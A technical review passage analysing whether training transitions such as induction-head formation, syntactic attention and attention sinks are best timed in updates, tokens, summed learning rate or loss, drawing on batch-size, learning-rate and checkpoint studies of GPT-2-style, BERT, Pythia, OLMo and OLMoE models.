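The formula predicts when a run reaches a given level of performance. Applying it to the start of a transition extends it beyond that purpose, so the following fit is only an illustration. At a context size of 1,024, Aoyama and colleagues measured average onsets at about update 3,210 with a batch size of 16, 970 with 128 and 810 with 512, and the fit uses these values.

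The smallest and largest of these batches determine the two unknowns. They give U_min ≈ 735 updates and B_crit ≈ 54 sequences, or about 55,000 tokens. For a batch size of 128, the formula then predicts

735 × (1 + 54 / 128) ≈ 1,045 updates

which is 8% above the measured average. The checkpoints are too far apart to choose between this prediction and the power law's 1,300. If the two onsets used for the fit lie anywhere between their neighboring checkpoints, the critical batch size could be anything from 39 to 72 sequences.

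The formula reproduces the weakening effect of batch size as batches get larger. It gives an average exponent of −0.54 between batch sizes of 16 and 128 and −0.18 between 128 and 512. The measured exponents are −0.58 and −0.13, while the power law gives −0.37 for both ranges.

The fit can't be extended to other context sizes by counting tokens instead of sequences. McCandlish and colleagues found that the total number of tokens per update was what mattered in their language model, but they used sequences of only 20 tokens. In the GPT-2-style model, the fit implies that the transition needs at least 41 million tokens, however small the batch. Yet the onset came at 21 million tokens with a context size of 64 and at 28 million with 256. The transition evidently needs fewer tokens when the context is shorter, perhaps because the head has fewer positions to search.

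The minimum of 735 updates does not apply to other models either. Xu's measurements suggest that Pythia's climb had begun by update 512, whereas the fit predicts an onset close to 735, because each Pythia update contains about 38 times as many tokens as the fitted critical batch.

After one billion tokens, the model trained with a batch size of 64 had the lowest validation loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training. That batch size is close to the fitted value of 54. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the onset stops moving beyond a batch size of about 128 because the gradient is already accurate enough.

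The agreement between 54 and 64 is weaker support than it looks. Under the theory, a smaller batch is never worse for a fixed number of tokens if the learning rate suits it. This explains why the loss rises above a batch size of 64, but not why it also rises below 64. The loss probably rises there because all the runs used the same peak learning rate, 0.0005, which may be too high for the noisy gradients of small batches.

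### Why Lv and colleagues saw constant updates

The theory could reconcile these runs with those of Lv and colleagues, whose models learned a harder copying task after around 38,000 updates at all three batch sizes. The comparison assumes that their batch sizes count sequences per processor. Their equating of 4,000 updates with about 1.85 billion tokens supports this. That is 462,500 tokens per update, close to the 524,288 expected if their standard batch of 64 sequences is per processor. If 64 were the total, each update would use only 65,536 tokens.

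On this reading, even their smallest batch, about 262,000 tokens, is well above the fitted critical batch of 55,000. The formula then predicts that the smallest-batch run needs 15% more updates than the largest-batch run, a difference that would be easy to miss in their results. Aoyama and colleagues used batches of 16 to 512 sequences, or about 16,000 to 524,000 tokens, which lie on both sides of the critical batch. The onset in their runs should therefore shift with batch size in both updates and tokens, as they observed.

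This inference combines results from two different transitions. The critical batch size comes from the onset of induction heads in a two-layer model, within the first few hundred million tokens, whereas Lv and colleagues measured six-token copying in a 12-layer model after 10 billion tokens or more. The critical batch size can change a great deal between such points.

### The critical batch size grows during training

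Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly at many points in the training of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a saved checkpoint and continue training from it in several branches, each with a different batch size.
2. If a branch's batch is k times the original, multiply its learning rate by √k.
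3. Train every branch on 2 billion more tokens and smooth the loss.
4. Take the largest batch whose loss is no more than 0.01 nats above that of any smaller batch.

The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, grew quickly and then leveled off around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens. The two models had similar curves. The noise scale, computed from the gradients alone, underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. Merrill and colleagues therefore advise against using it as a substitute for the critical batch size.

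Their plateau is about 300 times the 55,000 tokens fitted to the induction-head onsets. The stage of training surely explains part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the critical batch grows with the total number of training tokens to the power 0.47, so a run 100 times as long would have a critical batch about nine times as large. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses this rule to choose batch sizes.

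The definitions also differ. Under the 2018 formula, a run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum number of tokens. The branching method accepts a batch size if the loss stays within 0.01 nats after 2 billion tokens. Late in a run, the loss may fall by less than 0.01 nats over 2 billion tokens, so the method could accept a batch size that wastes much of the data.

The growth of the critical batch size complicates the reconciliation with Lv and colleagues. Their largest batch equals 256 OLMo documents. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the critical batch size had reached 2,048 documents by 168 billion tokens. It grew fastest early on, so it was probably already above 256 when copying appeared in Lv and colleagues' runs. Their batches would then be below the critical batch size for the loss, and progress should depend on tokens.

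Larger batches made each update lower the training loss more, but copying followed the number of updates. A single critical batch size can't account for both results. McCandlish and colleagues warn that different parts of the gradient can have very different noise scales, which would allow copying to have a much smaller critical batch size than the loss as a whole. This explanation is a guess, because no one has measured the noise scale of the weights involved in copying.

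The change over time also makes it practical to increase the batch during a run. Merrill and colleagues started training a model with 1,024 documents per update and doubled the batch at 168 billion tokens and again at 503 billion. After 608 billion tokens and a final stage with a falling learning rate, this run had used 43% fewer updates than one that stayed at 1,024, and had a slightly lower loss.

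Another run used 4,096 documents per update from the beginning. If induction heads need at least 700 updates, as in the illustration above, its transition could not have begun before about 12 billion tokens. But its loss after the final stage was within 0.002 nats of the loss of the run with 1,024 documents. Similar final losses are therefore weak evidence that an early transition came at the same token count in both runs.

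### Learning rate and batch size together

The formula for the critical batch size assumes that researchers choose the best learning rate for each batch size. Aoyama et al. and Lv et al. both kept the learning rate fixed, which alone can change which unit looks stable.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic optimizer, multiplies the batch gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. If its learning rate is very low, the overshooting term is negligible and every update lowers the loss by about ε|G|², whatever the batch size. At a tenth of ε_max, a run with a batch a quarter of the noise scale needs only 27% more updates than a run with a very large batch. If each run used the best rate for its batch size, the small-batch run would need five times as many updates as the large-batch run. A low fixed rate can therefore make the number of updates needed look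 constant across batch sizes, even far below the critical batch size.

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of its typical size. When the gradient is mostly noise, making the batch k times larger shrinks this estimate by a factor of √k. The useful part of each update therefore grows by a factor of √k at the same learning rate. Raising the learning rate by a factor of √k as well makes the useful part k times as large, so the run needs the same number of tokens as before.

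This is the square-root rule that Merrill and colleagues used in their branches. SGD has no such division, so its learning rate must rise by the full factor k, which is the linear rule. The table shows what happens when a small batch grows 16-fold, assuming that noise dominates throughout and the learning rate is low enough that overshooting is negligible.

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Updates needed | Tokens needed |
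|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Unchanged | The same | 16 times as many |
| SGD | 16 times as high | One sixteenth | The same |
| Adam | Unchanged | One quarter | 4 times as many |
| Adam | 4 times as high | One sixteenth | The same |

Both rules fail for large batches because, once the gradient is nearly free of noise, a larger batch no longer justifies a larger step. In the experiments of McCandlish and colleagues, the best learning rate for Adam rose in proportion to the batch size raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task. It then became roughly constant, usually at a batch size somewhat smaller than the noise scale.

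The runs of Aoyama and colleagues are probably closest to the case of Adam with an unchanged learning rate. For small batches, that case implies a batch exponent of −0.5, which is close to the measured −0.58 between 16 and 128 sequences and equal to the exponent in the square-root formula from the first version of their paper. If they had raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, the exponent for small batches might have been nearer −1, and the transition would have seemed to occur at a roughly constant number of tokens.

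The same reasoning gives another formula for a fixed rate:

U = U_min × √(1 + B_noise / B)

Fitting this formula to the onsets at batch sizes of 16 and 512 gives a minimum of about 590 updates and a noise scale of about 460 sequences, or 470,000 tokens. This noise scale is more than eight times the critical batch size from the earlier fit. The three formulas can be compared at two other batch sizes.

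| Formula | Predicted onset, batch size 128 | Predicted onset, batch size 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical batch, best rate for each batch | 1,045 | 10,600 |
| Adam with a fixed rate | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| Fitted power law | 1,300 | 4,700 |

All three predictions for a batch size of 128 fall between the same two checkpoints as the measured onset, so we can't use that onset to choose between them. The predictions differ more at small batch sizes. In Aoyama and Wilcox's earlier work, induction heads appeared somewhere between updates 7,800 and 15,600 with a batch size of 4, which favors the critical-batch formula. But their threshold rule places a transition later than the first knot does, so this is only weak evidence.

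If the noise scale is really 470,000 tokens, the batch sizes Lv and colleagues used are around it rather than far above it. The fixed-rate formula then predicts that their smallest batch needs about 1.4 times as many updates as their largest. This fits their finding of equal update counts less well than the 15% difference from the first fit, but it is still much closer to constant updates than to constant tokens.

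### Warm-up and decay

The learning rate also changes within a run. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, it fell along a cosine curve from the end of a 10-million-token warm-up to the end of the run. Because this schedule was fixed in tokens, the models' onsets occur at very different points in it. The last column assumes that the rate falls to zero by the end.

| Batch size | Context size | Share of updates before onset spent in warm-up | Onset as a share of the whole run | Learning rate at onset |
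|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 48% | 2% | About 100% of peak |
| 16 | 1,024 | 19% | 5% | 99% of peak |
| 512 | 1,024 | 2% | 43% | 62% of peak |

Decay therefore affects only the runs with large updates, whereas any delay from warm-up is greatest in those with small ones.

Lowering the learning rate also raises the noise scale. When McCandlish and colleagues temporarily cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the noise scale rose about 16-fold before returning to its earlier level. If the same inverse relation holds, decaying the learning rate to 62% of its peak would eventually raise the noise scale by a factor of about 1.6. The critical batch size therefore depends partly on the learning rate schedule.

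In Pythia, the onset may come while the learning rate is still rising. The peak rate is known for each model, but whether the onset comes before that peak depends on the length of the warm-up. If the warm-up lasted 1% of the run, the share that Aoyama and colleagues used, it would end at update 1,430. An onset near update 400 would then occur at less than 30% of the peak rate, and even update 1,000 would fall within the warm-up.

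Warm-ups can be much longer. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained Llama-style models with many combinations of peak rate and warm-up length, then held the rate constant. In runs of 128,000 updates, the best models warmed up for 30,000 to 50,000 updates, or 23% to 39% of the run. The shortest warm-up that prevented training from failing was often far shorter. It increased with higher peak rates, larger models and smaller batches, so changing any of these may require changing the warm-up too.

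### Summed learning rate as a unit

Lv and colleagues found that, at a fixed batch size, a higher learning rate made copying appear earlier and more strongly. They suggest that copying emerges once training reaches a certain "optimization intensity", which depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. The simplest such measure is the sum of the learning rates of all updates so far. If copying always began at the same value of this sum, doubling the learning rate throughout a run would halve the number of updates needed for copying to appear.

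A theoretical reason to try locating transitions by summed learning rate is that, when each step is small, SGD follows nearly the same path whether it takes 100 steps at one rate or 200 at half that rate. The equations that Zucchet and colleagues analyzed for the sudden improvement in sparse attention describe such a path, and their time variable corresponds to the summed learning rate.

Dividing the sum by the peak rate gives an easier number to read, the equivalent number of updates at the peak rate. For a linear warm-up of W updates followed by a constant rate, it is

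U − W / 2

once the warm-up is over. During the warm-up, it is U² / (2W). If a transition required 1,000 peak-rate updates, it would occur at update 1,500 after a warm-up of 1,000 updates, but only at update 10,000 with a warm-up of 50,000.

The six repeated settings allow a rough test. The table gives the spread of onsets in summed learning rate, calculated from Aoyama and colleagues' schedule, again assuming the learning rate decays to zero.

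| What changes | Spread in updates | Spread in tokens | Spread in summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, 16 to 512 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| Context size, 64 to 2,048 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| All six settings | 25 | 20 | 22 |

Correcting for the learning rate schedule brings the onsets somewhat closer together across context sizes, because it discounts the long warm-up of the runs with short sequences, but it slightly widens the spread across batch sizes. All these runs had the same peak rate, so they don't test how well the summed rate would handle different peaks. The batch experiment by Lv and colleagues doesn't test this either, because its runs share a schedule and therefore have the same summed rate at every update.

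According to Biderman and colleagues, Pythia's peak learning rate falls from 0.001 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 in the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. If all these models began their transition at the same update, their summed learning rate at onset would vary by a factor of 8.3.

The mismatch in updates would be smaller if the onset falls within the warm-up, because the summed learning rate then grows with the square of the number of updates. For equal sums, the 6.9-billion model would need √8.3, or 2.9, times as many updates as the smallest one. Under the regression on prefix matching, the factor is at most 1.8 for a hundredfold increase in size, so even this smaller predicted difference fits poorly. The peak-rate equivalent avoids the problem because it ignores the level of the peak, but it therefore cannot represent the effect of a higher rate that Lv and colleagues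 observed.

Summed learning rate is also a less reliable measure at high rates. Topollai and Choromanska explain this with a bowl-shaped loss, where each update multiplies the error in one direction by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the curvature. If the product is 0.02, one update multiplies the error by 0.98, and two updates at half the rate have almost exactly the same effect. If the product is 1.9, one update leaves 90% of the error, on the opposite side of the minimum, while two updates at half the rate leave only 0.25%, even though the summed learning rate is the same. If the product is above 2, the error grows with every update.

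Topollai and Choromanska found a related effect in their trained models. A run with a longer warm-up could overtake one with a shorter warm-up after both had reached the same peak learning rate, and then keep the lower loss despite a smaller summed learning rate. They tracked only the validation loss, so their experiments do not show whether a longer warm-up delays the formation of induction heads by as much as the summed rate would predict.

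## Using the training loss as the measure of progress

Some researchers have proposed comparing models at equal loss, because the loss measures what a run has achieved rather than the resources it has used. For example, they compare what models can do when each reaches a loss of 2.5 nats per token, instead of after each has trained on 10 billion tokens.

### OPT models at equal perplexity

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) published an early test in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*. They studied checkpoints of six models from the OPT family (125 million to 175 billion parameters), all trained with the same tokenizer on the same 300 billion tokens. At each checkpoint they measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on held-out text and accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

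The average accuracies of the six models largely overlapped when plotted against perplexity, but separated when plotted against FLOPs, tokens or updates. At equal FLOPs the smaller models did better, except the very smallest, while at equal tokens or updates the larger ones did. The overlap held across batch sizes from 0.5 million to 4 million tokens, although model size changed along with batch size.

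On six tasks that only the larger models could do by the end of training, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8 (a loss of 2.08 nats).

Xia and colleagues saw no phase change in anything they examined, but their checkpoints start too late to show induction heads forming. The first checkpoint is at 1 billion tokens for the smallest model and 8 billion for the three largest, and the transition is probably over by then.

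The researchers also generated text that was more probable under the 125-million-parameter model than under the 30-billion-parameter model. Models with the same validation perplexity differed in how well they predicted this text.

### A threshold at 2.2 nats

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), defines an ability as emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

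The main experiment followed three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve tasks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to climb. The threshold was about the same for all three models. When scores were plotted against compute instead, the models' curves did not line up on most tasks.

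Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens, each with a learning-rate schedule that ended at its own token count. The models' final scores again fell on shared curves. But they stayed near chance on the four harder tasks, so the evidence for the 2.2 threshold comes from only three runs.

The two papers differ on how sudden such improvements are. Xia and colleagues found that performance improves smoothly during training even on tasks where it jumps between finished models. Du and colleagues object to one of the measures behind this view, the perplexity of the correct answer, because the wrong answers can become more probable at the same time. The Brier score can also mislead. On four-option questions, a model that always gives "A" a probability of 1 scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75 (lower is better),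 although neither has learned anything about the questions.

### What equal loss evens out

More parameters and more tokens both lower the loss, so comparing at equal loss allows for both at once. For models trained on the same number of tokens, Du and colleagues use the formula

L = L∞ + (N₀ / M)^α

where M is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Suppose L∞ is 1.8, N₀ is 160 million and α is 0.5. Models with 250 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters then finish at losses of 2.6, 2.2 and 2.0. If an ability begins at 2.2, a chart of finished models shows it appearing above a billion parameters, even though the underlying threshold is one of loss.

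Comparing models at equal loss rather than at equal token counts also accounts for part of the effect of the learning-rate schedule. Lowering the learning rate near the end of a run usually reduces the loss quickly, so a model whose rate has been lowered can reach a given loss after fewer tokens than one still training at its peak rate.

### Two tokenizers, one text

The loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. In this invented example, two models assign the same probability to a text of 1,200 bytes, but their tokenizers divide it differently.

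| | Tokenizer 1 | Tokenizer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 300 | 400 |
| Total loss (nats) | 840 | 840 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Perplexity per token | 16.4 | 8.2 |
| Bits per byte | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Judged by a threshold of 2.2 nats per token, only the second model would have passed, although both predict the text equally well. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer:

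bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The threshold of 2.2 nats and the perplexity of 8 come from different tokenizers and different texts, so their closeness means little. Converting both to bits per byte would correct for the tokenizers but not the texts, because some text is easier to predict and a Chinese character usually takes three bytes while an English letter takes one. Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on one public validation set and adjusting for vocabulary.

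Evaluation sequences also have to be the same length. Olsson and colleagues point out that later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more text to draw on. If a model's loss averages 3.2 nats over the first 512 tokens of a document and 3.0 over the next 512, measuring it on all 1,024 tokens gives 3.1. This makes runs with different context sizes awkward to compare. Testing them all on 64-token sequences would be consistent, but it would hide most of what the long-context models gain from context.

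### Tests on other data

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test how far equal loss implies equal performance. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. For models trained on the same text, the relation barely changed with model size, context size (1,024 to 3,076 tokens), learning rate or schedule. Changing the tokenizer had only a minor effect once they measured loss in bits per byte. Even Mamba, an architecture without attention, gave nearly the same curve as Llama-style transformers.

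Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Two of their Llama-style models each had 417 million parameters and were each trained on about 8 billion tokens. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on C4, a more general web collection. Both had an average loss of 3.58 on five sets of general text, but on the correct answers to five sets of test questions, the average loss was 4.04 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 4.78 for the C4 model. Using a common validation set makes losses comparable, but models with equal losses can still have different abilities.

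These results apply less directly to early transitions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not report varying the batch size, and on some datasets their curves fitted poorly at high losses, which mostly occur early in training.

The choice of validation text can even reverse a comparison between models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined published results for models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another large text collection. At a given loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, but at a given loss on computer code, the C4 models did better.

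Lourie and colleagues also found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. This is weaker evidence against measuring progress by loss than it seems, because they counted sudden improvement as a failure of prediction. An ability that always appears suddenly at the same loss would be ideal for locating a transition. Tasks with noisy scores or no trend are a problem, because they have no clear onset in any unit.

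More recent work has found the same kind of limit in chemical language models. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that pretraining loss fell steadily with more parameters and more data, yet in some settings it failed to predict performance on downstream tasks. More encouragingly, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* reports that, across more than 1,400 checkpoints, models went through the same phases in the same order, matching the statistics of progressively longer word sequences. But this does not imply that each phase begins at the same loss in every model.

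### Equal loss, unequal copying

The most direct evidence against loss as a universal measure of progress comes from Lv and colleagues, who varied the batch size and found that models with similar losses copied better if they had been trained for more updates.

The loss also leveled off after about 5 billion tokens, long before the surge in six-token copying at 15 billion. This delay alone does not rule out that the surge comes at the same loss in every run, since the loss could still have been falling slowly when the curve looked flat. The comparison between batch sizes is stronger evidence against this because it shows different abilities at about the same loss.

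A flat loss curve makes the onset hard to locate. If the loss falls by only 0.1 nats over 5 billion tokens, an error of 0.02 nats shifts the onset by a billion tokens. The flatness also makes the onset spread misleading when it is measured in loss. If loss falls in proportion to the token count to the power −0.1, a spread of 1.05 in loss corresponds to a spread of 1.6 in tokens. A fair comparison would require converting the loss at each onset into the token count at which one reference run reaches that loss.

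The training loss may barely change when the six-token ability appears, because it averages over all tokens. Suppose a new skill matters for one token in a thousand and raises the probability of the correct token there from 5% to 95%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.9 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.003 nats. Exact copying of random strings probably matters for very few tokens in ordinary text. Lv and colleagues suggest that most of the later fall in loss came from other abilities.

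An ability that contributes little to the average loss can still be predictable from it. Exam questions and word problems also make up little of the training text, yet Du and colleagues' three large models scored similarly on them at equal loss. Those models used about 2.8, 8.7 and 18 million tokens per update, so they had made very different numbers of updates when they reached the same loss.

The average loss is a good measure of progress on an ability if changes in training affect both in the same way. In the runs of Lv and colleagues, larger batches improved the loss much more than they improved copying. Loss can therefore still be a good unit for comparing model sizes, even for rare abilities, but when the batch size changes, the same loss may no longer correspond to the same level of ability.

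Dropout, which randomly disables part of the network during training, may also change the loss at which a transition occurs. When Lv and colleagues applied it to 10% of the attention weights, the surge in copying came at 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion. A model usually has a higher loss after fewer tokens, so the surge probably came at a higher loss than it did without dropout, though they do not report the loss for that run.

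### The bump in the loss curve

Induction heads raise a different problem because they lower the average loss noticeably as they form. The loss then partly measures the transition it is supposed to locate.

Using the training loss as the horizontal axis can make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose the loss is falling by 0.1 nats every 1,000 updates, and then induction heads form over 200 updates and lower it by an extra 0.3 nats. On a chart against updates, the transition is 200 updates wide. On a chart against loss, it covers 0.32 nats, the same distance as 3,200 updates at the earlier rate, so it looks 16 times wider relative to the training before it.

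Using the loss at the onset, before the heads have had much effect, avoids most of this problem. Researchers could also calculate the loss only on tokens that copying cannot help predict, such as those at the start of a text. Either measure would show how much the model had learned by other means when the transition began.

Even then, models of different sizes seem unlikely to share a loss threshold for forming induction heads. At a fixed batch and context size, they begin the transition at roughly the same token count, and larger models usually have a lower loss at that point. It is uncertain how much lower, because the gap between large and small models may still be narrow so early in training.

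Whether the transition occurs at the same training loss across batch sizes depends on whether batch size affects induction heads and the average loss in the same way. Records of the training loss at each onset would settle this, but Aoyama and colleagues relate the onset to the final validation loss instead. That relationship is not monotonic, so models with earlier transitions do not always finish with a lower loss.

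## Checking other transitions and other model families

The evidence for a combined unit comes almost entirely from induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether the timing of other transitions is also independent of model size and tracks token-weighted updates. Testing the second point requires runs that differ in batch size or context size, since otherwise tokens are updates times a constant. Few studies of other transitions include such runs.

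### Syntactic attention in BERT

In "The old dog chased a cat", a grammatical analysis links "old" to "dog" and "cat" to "chased". Some attention heads come to link words in the same way. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this syntactic attention structure in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. To measure it, they pick the head that best predicts each type of grammatical relation, then count how often that head's strongest attention link joins a word to one it is grammatically related to.

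They trained BERT-base, a 12-layer masked language model, with three random seeds. A masked model predicts hidden tokens, here 15% of the total, from the text on both sides of them. Each update used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or 131,072 tokens.

The loss dropped steeply between updates 20,000 and 30,000, or 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. The syntactic score jumped at the start of this drop. Later in the drop, the models improved abruptly on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

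For a curve f and a spacing Δ, the onset in this study is the point t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The rule picks the point where the curve bends upward most sharply. Summaries sometimes say it picks the steepest point, which comes later. On the invented prefix-matching curve, which has its first knot at update 689 and its steepest slope at update 1,000, the rule gives update 800.

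The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous scores, and when they plotted against the overall size of the weights instead of the number of updates. A badly chosen scale is therefore unlikely to have caused them. But the three runs used the same batch size and context size, so their agreement doesn't show whether the timing of the jumps depends on tokens or updates.

Masked training also makes "tokens" ambiguous. By update 20,000, BERT has read 2.6 billion tokens but predicted only about 390 million of them. A GPT-style model predicts every token it reads, so anyone comparing the two kinds of model has to choose whether to count tokens read or tokens predicted.

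Chen and colleagues also added a term to the loss that penalized attention between grammatically related words. Models trained with this penalty throughout never developed the syntactic structure and never showed the abrupt improvement on BLiMP. The loss still dropped suddenly, but around update 6,000, and Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to a competing strategy. A sudden drop in the loss therefore doesn't identify which transition has happened. No count of updates, tokens or FLOPs could have predicted this difference in outcome, because the penalty left all three the same.

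### The same structure in GPT-2 and Pythia

Aoyama and Wilcox looked for syntactic attention structure in left-to-right language models. They adapted the score because only the later word of a pair can attend to the earlier one in these models. In Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, the structure appeared at around 512 million tokens, close to the checkpoint at update 256. The timing seems to depend as little on model size as it does for induction heads, although the checkpoints in that range are a factor of two apart and could hide smaller differences.

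In a two-layer GPT-2-style model with a batch size of 4, the score rose between 16 and 64 million tokens. At a context size of 1,024, this is between about updates 3,900 and 15,600. (The same paper gives Pythia's batch size as 2,048, but that is its context size.)

We can try the exponents fitted to induction heads on this second transition. An update in the small model counts as 4^0.37 × 1,024^0.62, or about 123 token-weighted updates, and one in Pythia counts as about 1,470. The table gives the onset spread between the two models.

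| Unit | Spread for syntactic attention | Spread for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 15 to 61 | 16 |
| Tokens | 8 to 34 | 31 |
| Token-weighted updates | 1.3 to 5.1 | 1.3 |

For both transitions, the onsets in the two settings are closer together when measured in the combined unit than in updates or tokens. This is the best available sign that the formula applies beyond induction heads, but it comes from only one pair of settings, which also differ in training text, depth and context size. Aoyama and Wilcox trained further models with other batch sizes, and Aoyama and colleagues describe the effect on syntactic attention as similar to that on induction heads. Fitting separate exponents to those onsets would be a stronger test.

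BERT does not fit, because its onset near update 20,000 corresponds to about 7.4 million token-weighted updates, 20 times the figure for Pythia. Masking could explain some of the delay, since each BERT update contains only about 20,000 predictions. The learning rate is another likely cause. BERT's peak rate was 0.0001, a tenth of the rate for the smallest Pythia model, and its warm-up took up the first 10,000 of the roughly 20,000 updates before the onset.

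### N-gram phases

Michaelov and colleagues found that different models go through the same phases in the same order. These phases are based on n-grams, or sequences of n tokens. A model's early predictions resemble counts of single tokens, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. Aoyama and colleagues say their result might extend to other transitions, and they cite this work and a study of learning curves by Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) as examples of research on them.

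They also describe an experiment by Edelman and colleagues (2024) that produces similar phases within a single context. Each training sequence contains a few symbols and follows its own random rules about which symbol comes next. The model first gives every symbol equal probability, then uses the frequency of each symbol in the sequence, then the frequency of each pair. After A A A B A A A B A A A B, the second method gives A a probability of 75%, because nine of the twelve symbols are A. The third gives A nearly 100%, because the sequence ends in B and A followed both earlier Bs. Induction heads carry out the third method.

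A consistent order does not favor any unit, because updates, tokens and FLOPs all increase throughout a run.

The onset of each phase could still show whether its timing depends on tokens or updates, because each Pythia update contains about four times as many tokens as an update in the GPT-2 replications that Michaelov and colleagues also studied. The table shows how far apart the two model families would enter a phase under three hypotheses, assuming that the replications used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update.

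| Phase begins at a fixed number of | Spread in updates | Spread in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 | 1 |
| Updates | 1 | 4 |
| Token-weighted updates | 2 | 2 |

Pythia's early checkpoints are a factor of two apart, which is barely close enough to distinguish these cases. The two families were also trained on different text, which alone could change when the phases occur.

### Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE in updates

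Xu followed two kinds of attention head, induction heads and attention sinks, through the training of three models. An attention sink is a head that attends to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Xu counts a head as a sink if its attention to the first token is at least 30 times a baseline and stands out more than its attention to any other type of target.

Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains 64 small subnetworks and sends each token through eight of them. It has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for any one token. Its training used about 4.2 million tokens per update, twice as many as either of the other two.

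The table gives, in tokens, the first checkpoint at which each model passed a milestone. The brackets give the range of updates in which the model must have passed it.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 6.3B (512–3,000) | 23B (5,000–11,000) | 20B (by 5,000) |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 6.3B (512–3,000) | 264B (56,000–126,000) | 41B (5,000–10,000) |
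| 50% of heads are sinks | 300B (38,000–143,000) | 264B (56,000–126,000) | 419B (25,000–100,000) |
| 70% of heads are sinks | Never | 264B (56,000–126,000) | 1,677B (200,000–400,000) |

In all three models, half the heads had become sinks only much later in training than the induction heads formed, at least five times as far into the run even on the least favorable reading of the checkpoints. Because each comparison is within a single run, this ratio is the same in tokens, updates or FLOPs. The formation of induction heads and the point at which half the heads are sinks therefore cannot be parts of a single transition. In Pythia, however, the first sinks may have appeared together with the induction heads.

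Differences between the models are harder to interpret. OLMo reaches the 50% milestone at 264 billion tokens and OLMoE at 419 billion, but the possible ranges for all three models overlap, both in tokens and in updates, so all three could have crossed at the same point.

OLMo reached the 10% milestone after at least 18 times as many updates as Pythia. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens per update, so the ratio is the same in tokens, and the difference doesn't come from the choice of unit. The training text could be the cause, but the two models also differ in architecture, and Xu examined only one run of each.

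OLMoE differs from the other two in both update size and architecture, so the comparison can't separate the effect of larger updates from that of the experts.

### Abrupt or gradual

The share of sinks in OLMo rose from 7% to 70% between two neighboring checkpoints, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition and the rise in the other two models gradual. The contrast depends partly on the choice of horizontal axis.

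Xu chose checkpoints spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Per doubling of training, OLMo gained about 54 percentage points, while Pythia gained about 11 between updates 3,000 and 10,000. But Pythia's average gain per update was larger. It went from no sinks at update 512 to 30% at update 10,000, or about 3 points per 1,000 updates. OLMo's jump occurred somewhere within a gap of 70,000 updates, averaging 0.9 points per 1,000 over that gap.

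OLMo may still have changed much faster than this average, for instance if the whole jump happened within 5,000 updates. Only checkpoints inside the gap could show that. Without them, the claim that OLMo's transition was sharper is supported only on a logarithmic time axis.

### When did induction begin in OLMo?

Xu gives conflicting accounts of when OLMo's induction heads appeared. In the table of milestones, three heads are above the threshold by 23 billion tokens. In another table, one of the three heads in the finished model had passed by 2 billion tokens, the second by 10 billion and the third only at the end, at 3,048 billion. When discussing how the heads changed, Xu dates the first appearance to about 10 billion and says that no head later dropped out. But if three heads had passed by 23 billion and none dropped out, the final set of three would have been complete by then.

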